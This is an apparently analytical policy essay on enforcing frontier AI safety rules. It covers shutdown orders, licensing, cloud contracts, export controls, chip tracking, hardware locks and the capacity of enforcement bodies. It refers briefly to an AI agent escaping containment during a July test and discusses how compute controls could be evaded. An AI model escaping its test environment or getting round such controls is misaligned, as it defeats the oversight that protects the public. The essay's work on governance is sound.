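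The developer would carry out the shutdown itself, save the model's weights and confirm that it had obeyed. The bill then requires the department to check this, for example by inspecting the site or the system's activity records. An appeal would not suspend the order.

Disobeying would cost up to $20 million a day. A developer earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would take in about $185 million a day. If most of that came from a single model, paying the penalty could cost less than switching the model off. The department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order. A developer that ignored the court would be in contempt, but the model would keep running during the court proceedings.

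### What a licence for release misses

Requiring approval before release works best when the danger comes from the release, for instance when a model would help customers make weapons. It does not stop an agent from escaping during a test, a thief from copying the weights of an unfinished model, or a developer from using an unapproved model to run its own research. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A release licence would have required nothing more of the company, which could have kept using the model internally.

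The drug reforms suggest requiring permission at several stages. A developer could need one permit for a large training run, another for internal use or dangerous testing, and a third for release. The first permit could depend on how the developer protects the weights, who monitors the run and who can stop it, but not on what the model can do, because nobody knows that before training.

At each stage, the authority must first know there is something to license. A release is public, but a company can easily conceal a model in its data centre. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register themselves, but a registered company could still have a model that the authority doesn't know about.

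The authority also needs honest access to the developer's evidence and models. If a developer withholds evidence, the authority can refuse to approve the model. But a licence gives little protection against a developer that submits false evidence, or that gets approval for one version of a model and uses another. The authority would have to repeat some tests itself and check later that the developer is using the approved version.

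Finally, if an authority orders a shutdown, an inspector can watch the developer switch off the servers running the model but can't easily prove that no other copy exists. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte in a common format, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Running that copy for many users would still take a lot of hardware, which is harder to hide.

### Too few assessors, too much power for incumbents

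Critics of licensing doubt that anyone could do all this testing. ARI says that no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, and concludes that the government has to do the work first. Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly.

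The two approaches fail differently when there are too few assessors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an assessor begins a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client, so if nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Under a strict approval rule, no developer could release anything until assessors were available. That protects the public better, but a government that had blocked every new model for lack of assessors would come under heavy pressure to approve some without proper tests.

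Licensing can also protect companies that already dominate the market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a long application, and its experts will probably help write the standards. The FRONTIER Act reduces this advantage by using revenue and spending thresholds to exempt smaller developers. But a small developer can also build a dangerous model, and has less to lose. If the authority could reliably measure what a model can do, a rule based on that would be fairer to small companies that do harmless work.

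The hardest objection to answer is that a licence needs a standard, and nobody has settled how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the model has a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $40 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, though few people would knowingly approve it. The developer would also supply much of the evidence for the $50 billion estimate.

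Fathom's answer is to let licensed assessors compete to develop better methods, and to remove those whose methods fail. This could work for common, visible failures, but a method for preventing catastrophes might look good for years only because no catastrophe had happened. An authority can start with conditions it already knows how to check. It could refuse permission for a dangerous test unless the machines had no route to the internet, an outside tester had tried to break out of the test environment, and a named person was required to stop the test after certain alerts. Meeting these conditions wouldn't show that a model is safe, but they would have addressed much of what went wrong in July.

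### Stop powers in contracts

Until Congress passes a law, a contract can give someone else the power to stop a developer. Cloud companies' terms usually let them suspend a customer that breaks their rules. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice and no order from any authority. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the hosting, and Parler was offline for about a month.

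A cloud company could write similar terms into its contracts for dangerous AI tests. The contract might require the developer to report any escape, and let the cloud company suspend the work if an outside evaluator said containment had failed. It would also have to protect the cloud company from lawsuits over honest mistakes, or the company's lawyers would advise it to wait.

Funders can also enforce safety conditions, but more slowly. An investor can pay in instalments and withhold the next one if the developer breaks a condition. A lender can demand early repayment, but the developer may not believe the threat, because early repayment might bankrupt the developer and leave the lender unpaid.

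Those who hold these powers often don't want to use them. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI, so each would lose money by stopping its customer. The parties to a contract can also agree to drop a safety clause once it becomes inconvenient, unless the contract requires the consent of an outsider, such as the evaluator or an attorney general. A developer that owns its data centres and funds itself doesn't need a contract with a cloud provider or outside funder.

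## What can be enforced through chips and data centres?

Even a developer that owns its data centres has to get its chips from another company. Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of specialised processors, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

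In this field, "compute" means chips and data centres, as well as the number of operations they perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than training data or algorithms: large training runs use enough power to be noticeable, a supplier can refuse to provide chips, and anyone with the right records can count operations. An authority can therefore put duties on chipmakers and data-centre operators, who can refuse or stop a developer without the developer's agreement. In the extreme case, an operator can cut the power to a whole building.

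In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin doubts that controls on chips and data centres can achieve much. He argues that nuclear inspectors have something to inspect, whereas AI chips are on general sale, data centres have many uses, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He concludes that no government can constrain AI development worldwide, but accepts that governments can hold companies in their own territory to account. Today's frontier developers are mostly well-known companies whose enormous data centres would be hard to hide. An authority's main difficulty in acting against them is that few laws require their suppliers to act.

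### Export controls and chip registries

Export controls depend least on a developer's compliance because they bind the seller, which must get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China this way since 2022.

Until recently, export controls covered the shipment of chips much more clearly than their use. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in another country, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called the path of least resistance. The US Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount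 of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train such a model.

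An operator also needs permission if it starts serving a covered customer with chips already installed in its data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Withholding information can therefore block the delivery of chips, whereas under most AI safety laws a developer that withholds information makes a breach harder to prove.

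The rule quickly led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. But the rule's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. The department had also backed a bill that would have given it this power. The bill passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate. A data-centre operator could therefore argue in court that Congress never granted the department this power.

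A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. No complete registry exists, but governments have begun to collect some of the information. Under the November rule, American companies that receive chips in five countries where the risk of smuggling is high are exempt from the licence requirement only if suppliers report the buyer, product, quantity and destination every month. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

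Even without such powers, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. An authority that could demand sales records from a handful of chipmakers should be able to trace more. Under licensing alone, a developer could still hide an unapproved model. But the model has to run on some chips, and an inspector with a chip registry would know which buildings to visit.

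These controls depend on the customer's nationality, though, not its safety record, so Nvidia can keep selling chips to an American developer that has broken its own safety framework. A legislature could also bar sales to a developer that had defied a halt order, but the developer would keep the chips it already had.

### What a cloud company can see

A developer that rents its chips gives the cloud company a fairly detailed record of what it does. Cloud companies already log, for billing and maintenance, the number and type of chips each customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari rates this evidence as usable today.

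The records can also suggest what kind of work a customer is doing. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. This is evidence against Koonin's claim that a training run on rented chips looks just like weather forecasting. But suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half its alerts would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a customer tries to disguise the work.

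A law could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, report big training runs and cut off service when an authority orders it. President Biden's 2023 executive order started on the first two by calling for identity checks on foreign customers and reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check the training figures that developers report. This gap is serious because, according to Anthropic, outsiders usually misjudge how much computing its models took.

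Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that each cloud company add up the chip-hours a customer uses and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer would reach a threshold of 10^26 operations after roughly 70 million chip-hours. A warning at half the threshold would go out after 35 million. If a customer divided its work among several cloud companies, someone would have to combine their counts.

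Cutting off service is technically simple, but the power to order it adds little when the developer is its own cloud company. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. An authority would need its own inspectors in those data centres, or some control built into the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply with a digital signature that identifies it. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

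distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply wouldn't prove that the chip had left Malaysia, because a busy network also causes delays.

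Location verification needs no new chips. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found such checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining them with a few inspections. The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to sign its replies, which someone with physical access might extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by tiny physical differences instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

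In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called location requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this. But on 30 November, days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence.

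CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, though the new requirement should raise the share.

The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law in early December. The Act would do little about developers whose chips are in the United States, and it would not let anyone disable a chip found in an unauthorised location. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

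### Chips with built-in limits

The most ambitious designs would build enforcement into the hardware. The best known are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor". All instructions and data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, confirm to an outsider that the chip had followed a rule, or block computations that broke the rule.

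One use is to ration a chip's computation. The authority sends a digitally signed licence for a certain number of operations, the processor counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops until a new licence arrives. For 10,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, a month's allowance would be about 10^25 operations. The authority could stop the chips by not renewing the licence, without having to discover a breach, win a case or persuade the developer to switch anything off.

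An alternative design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip. Ansari reports that each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers. Adapting these would be the cheapest option, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can access them so easily that they can't be trusted if the chip's owner is dishonest.

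None of these designs was ready in April 2026, when Ansari cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. A 2024 estimate put development at 18 months to four years, and then another four years before enough data centres had the new chips. If chipmakers began in January 2027, an authority could start relying on them between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Outsiders would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest cameras and resident observers at each stage of production, and thorough tests on a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 sabotaged devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

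1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If 5,000 devices were sabotaged, the chance of testing at least one of them would exceed 99%. But extracting a powerful model might require sabotaging only one device, and the chance of testing that one is 0.1%. Random tests would therefore protect much better against secret large-scale training than against theft of a model.

### Which rules a chip can apply

A chip can only compare numbers and check signatures, so it can't decide what "adequate containment" means, as a judge could. A rule such as "stop after 10^25 operations unless a new licence arrives" comes close to what hardware can apply, but somebody still has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, how to add up the work of chips training the same model, and whether a chip should stop if its internet connection fails. Because chips would apply these rules without a court to interpret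 them, a mistake could halt thousands of machines or let a prohibited run continue.

| Rule | What would show a breach? | What exists today? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips in permitted countries | Slow replies to a nearby server; inspections | Software, in limited use |
| Supply only permitted customers | Ownership and customer records | Export rules for some foreign customers |
| Stay below a set amount of computing | Cloud records, or a secure counter on the chip | Cloud records only |
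| Run only an approved model | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights | Designs |
| Keep a dangerous test contained | No reliable signal on the chip | Nothing in hardware |
| Release only a safe model | No reliable signal on the chip | Nothing in hardware |

The fingerprint in the fourth row is a short code calculated from a model's weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. An evaluator could test a model and sign its fingerprint, and the chips would run only that version. This would stop a developer from getting approval for one model and using another. However, even a small update would require a new signature, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether the model was safe.

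In July, OpenAI failed in its duty to keep a dangerous test contained. A location check or a limit on operations would not have detected this failure, because nothing suggests that the company used the wrong chips or too many of them.

### How control of compute leaks

Restrictions on chips become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of an enforcement system to fail. Satellites reliably spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s today and better methods cut that number to a third each year, it will need about 11,000 after two years, and soon afterwards could fit in a building that satellites may not find.

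Tracking each new chip from the factory remains useful for longer because it doesn't depend on the size of the building that houses the chips. This is a good reason to start a registry early, while hidden capacity is still hard to assemble.

A change in the law cannot by itself add tamper-proof enclosures to the millions of chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, though engineers might retrofit some features. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner.

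Smuggling adds to that number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to deceive TSMC into supplying more than two million chips.

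Nvidia calls the diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. But some evidence suggests that restricted chips have mattered to leading Chinese developers. Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with computer-generated random numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the chip. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had already disclosed it. An authority can therefore sometimes learn what hardware a developer used without asking it, although the traces can't show whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

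Chip controls are weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. Running a downloaded copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, though an authority might still limit how many copies one company runs at once.

### Privacy, security and state power

Cloud records and location data can reveal business secrets, and a government could use them to watch companies it has no reason to suspect. CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that under the Chip Security Act chipmakers would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. This would protect privacy, but the authorities would depend on chipmakers to report their own customers.

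*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking would create new targets for hackers, burden honest companies and do little to stop determined smugglers, who could reroute or disable the checks. With the delay method, rerouting a signal slows the reply, so it can't make a distant chip look near, and an inspector can look for a chip that stops replying. The low cost estimates suggest that the burden on honest companies would be small. But any system that collects the locations of millions of valuable chips would need strong protection against hackers.

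Operating licences, without which a chip stops working, are a greater security risk than location checks. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key, or found a flaw in the lock, might be able to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Critics compare chip controls to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read people's messages. The comparison is unfair to location checks, which don't unlock anyone's data, but it is more apt for licences because of the shutdown risk.

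Foreign buyers also worry that the country controlling the licences could use them against them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator said that Nvidia's H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia says it doesn't install secret tracking devices. Even unfounded suspicions could push customers towards other chipmakers, leaving the authority with less control than before.

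Aarne and Petrie would answer these suspicions with open designs that experts from many countries could examine. If rival countries still didn't trust each other, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. Neither country could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to evade the rules, though either might be able to stop the chip.

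A government that decides which chips may run could also abuse that power at home by cutting off a developer that criticises it. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several independent approvers to agree before the rules change, with a fixed set of basic rules as a fallback. A legislature could also require licences only for very large clusters and let developers challenge refusals in court. The court would need to rule quickly, because a developer whose chips had stopped would lose money every day it waited.

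## What does enforcement rely on in place of the developer?

A government that can switch off a developer's chips could misuse that power or never use it. Weaker tools, such as audits, lawsuits and licences, carry the same risk because they move a task from the developer to somebody else, who needs the skill, money and independence to do it. An authority also needs legal power over the developer and the will to use it.

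Licensing requires less of an authority than fining does, because the developer has to supply the evidence. This let Frances Kelsey, almost alone, keep thalidomide off the American market. But an authority that doesn't understand the evidence may block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

### Staff and money

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, Christoph reports. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, but rigid EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, according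 to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

Suppose a full investigation of one developer takes ten people a year. An office of 35 could run three investigations at once, and an office of 160 could run 16. If ten developers each committed a breach that year, the smaller office could investigate at most three. A developer that disputed every request might double the work, leaving the smaller office enough staff for only one other case. Each uncooperative developer therefore reduces the authority's chance of catching the others.

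The American authority is much smaller. CAISI, which the government recently renamed CAISSI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan brings this to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the agency will need nearly $100 million.

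Even a developer that only just met the July FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than 300 times CAISI's regular budget. An authority doesn't need to match this, because checking a test costs far less than training a model, but it has to hire from the same small group of experts as developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggests recruiting them for "tours of duty". That could fill posts quickly, though an expert who expects to return to industry may not want to anger a future employer.

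California's Department of Justice is much larger, but few of its staff could interpret an AI agent's logs. For the whole department, the governor's budget proposed 6,093 positions and $691 million for legal services in 2026–27, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme. A later attorney general could probably drop it, because a bill that would have required such a programme had stalled in committee, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025).

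Paying for more enforcers would not be difficult. Eichelberger (2026) reports that California recently asked for $4.1 million to fill 16 antitrust posts, or about $256,000 each. At that price, 40 AI enforcers would cost about $10 million a year, which the state could recover from large developers, as New York's law does for its AI office. Finding enforcers with the right skills is harder. California has adopted standards for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These let the state draw on outside experts, but it still needs someone who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

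### Pressure not to act

President Trump, who threatened tariffs after the European Commission fined Google in July, also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The pressure can also fall on individuals, as in December 2025, when the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

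The Google fine shows that the Commission doesn't always give in to American pressure, but that pressure could still make a fine smaller or later, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The Commission's cases are slow even without it. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large platforms in 2023, yet imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028.

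CAISI has less protection from its own government. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor left after about three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could mute unwelcome findings, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI more money and influence.

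An authority can have good testers and still make decisions for other reasons. CAISI, for example, had little influence in June. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government imposed export controls, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president.

Developers and their investors also spend money to influence lawmaking. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, twice CAISI's annual appropriation, to a group that supports AI safeguards.

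### Should federal law override state law?

Congress could also remove some enforcers by blocking state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. A narrower version appeared in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

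Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors then divided the 269-page draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the proposal would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place.

There is a good argument for a single federal regime. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Illinois lets developers pay their auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors, who may therefore compete to be lenient. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with complicated rules that no state agency can match. Bullock nonetheless concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, because its override was too broad and would block stronger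 state laws that might pass as the risks grew.

The override might also have applied more broadly than its wording suggests. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on selling meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Bullock argues that, by the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots if developers could obey it only by changing how they train models. California's suit against OpenAI would probably have survived, because the draft exempted laws that apply to every business, but OpenAI could still have argued that an order about its test environments regulates development.

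Replacing state enforcers with a federal one would weaken enforcement if the federal one did nothing. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Congress could reduce this risk by delaying any override of state law until the federal authority had licensed auditors and completed its first reviews.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an authority comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation, because a rule that keeps competitors out can be worth more to them than a subsidy that attracts new ones. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials who learn about AI mainly from developers may gradually adopt the developers' idea of what is reasonable.

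OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development.

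Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said these costs could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had told California's governor that young companies often can't absorb the cost of compliance. But the proposal addresses the kind of failure that happened in July, and OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays". Kimura thinks both explanations could be true.

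The moat argument is not very convincing while SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large companies. It would be more convincing if legislators extended the new rules to small developers. The proposal may also burden OpenAI less than it appears to, since the company already had a monitoring tool running on 27 June. OpenAI's support for state inspections, or for fines large enough to hurt it, would be better evidence of its motives. California can adopt a useful rule without settling the question of motive, and can exempt small companies that don't run dangerous tests.

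Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. David Sacks has called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wants to eliminate open-source competition by restricting Chinese models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. He may be right about their motives, but companies that build products on those cheap models would also gain if the restrictions failed.

### Developers abroad and models already public

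The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission can fine such a company or cut off its access to the European market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If an American company has no property in Europe, the fine is hard to collect, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

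A developer with many European customers has more to lose, but only up to the value of that market. Suppose its worldwide turnover is €50 billion and its EU profit is €1 billion a year. It would probably pay a single maximum fine of €1.5 billion to stay, but it would do better to leave if it expected that fine every year.

Developers sometimes leave a market only as a bargaining move. OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection authority, then returned about four weeks later with better privacy notices and age checks. In 2024, Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

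If a developer leaves the EU market, Europeans are safer from bad advice from its chatbot, but no safer from an agent that escapes during a test in California. The Commission would also lose much of its legal basis for asking about such tests. Only a government with power over the developer's staff, data centres or suppliers could then stop the tests.

Published weights are even harder to control. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model themselves.

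An authority can instead put duties on the companies that host or run such a model. SAN reports that the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, but officials who feared stifling innovation won the argument. Such a rule could restrict large cloud companies, but not a criminal with a private copy. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. An authority therefore has the best chance of controlling a model before its weights are published, and if the developer is foreign, this usually requires help from the developer's government.

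### More than one enforcer

When one authority stops enforcing a law, another can sometimes take over. California wanted the 16 antitrust posts because federal enforcement had declined, according to Eichelberger. If three authorities each had a 30% chance of acting on a breach, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

But if all three enforcers were waiting for the same incident report from the developer, the chance might be little better than 30%. Having more of them also creates more opportunities for abuse. If each had a 5% chance of bringing an unjustified case, a developer would have a 14% chance of facing at least one. It might also receive conflicting orders.

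The EU chose less overlap between enforcers. Under the AI Act, national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but only the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model. Christoph argues that this avoids the slow and uneven enforcement of EU privacy law by 27 countries. But if the Commission gives in to American pressure, no national authority can bring the same case.

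### Letting private parties sue

A legislature can also let private parties enforce a statute. Illinois and Texas have similar laws on collecting fingerprints and face scans, but Illinois lets individuals sue, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 and eventually received a $650 million settlement. Texas passed its law in 2009, but its attorney general didn't bring the first case under it until 2022, and nobody else could enforce it in the meantime. That case, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement.

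Illinois also shows how private suits can go too far. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints, after the state's highest court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. The legislature reduced the potential damages in 2024.

The US Clean Water Act has a more cautious design. Private groups can sue a polluter, but they must usually give 60 days' notice and cannot proceed if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Penalties go to the Treasury, but a group that wins can recover its legal fees. This gives groups a reason to bring strong cases without paying them for every violation.

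SB 53 could use a similar rule for breaches that outsiders can see, such as failing to publish a safety framework. The rule would help much less with a dangerous internal test. Groups suing polluters can often prove a violation from the companies' own monthly reports, but AI tests have no equivalent public record. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show that they suffered a concrete injury. And a developer may be less willing to report an incident to an authority that promises leniency if a private group can still sue.

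### Watching the enforcer

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates to punishment, but they worried that it might become too friendly with companies. They therefore suggested giving public-interest groups all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to sue. A company would then have to win over a public-interest group as well as the regulator. Because that group could also become too friendly with companies, other groups should be able to compete for its place.

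In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project had to argue from OpenAI's published documents. With the access that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, it could have seen the test results behind OpenAI's decision. An AI authority that gave such access would have to screen the group's staff and withhold details that could help attackers or competitors. A group that opposed every compromise could also make developers less willing to talk to the authority.

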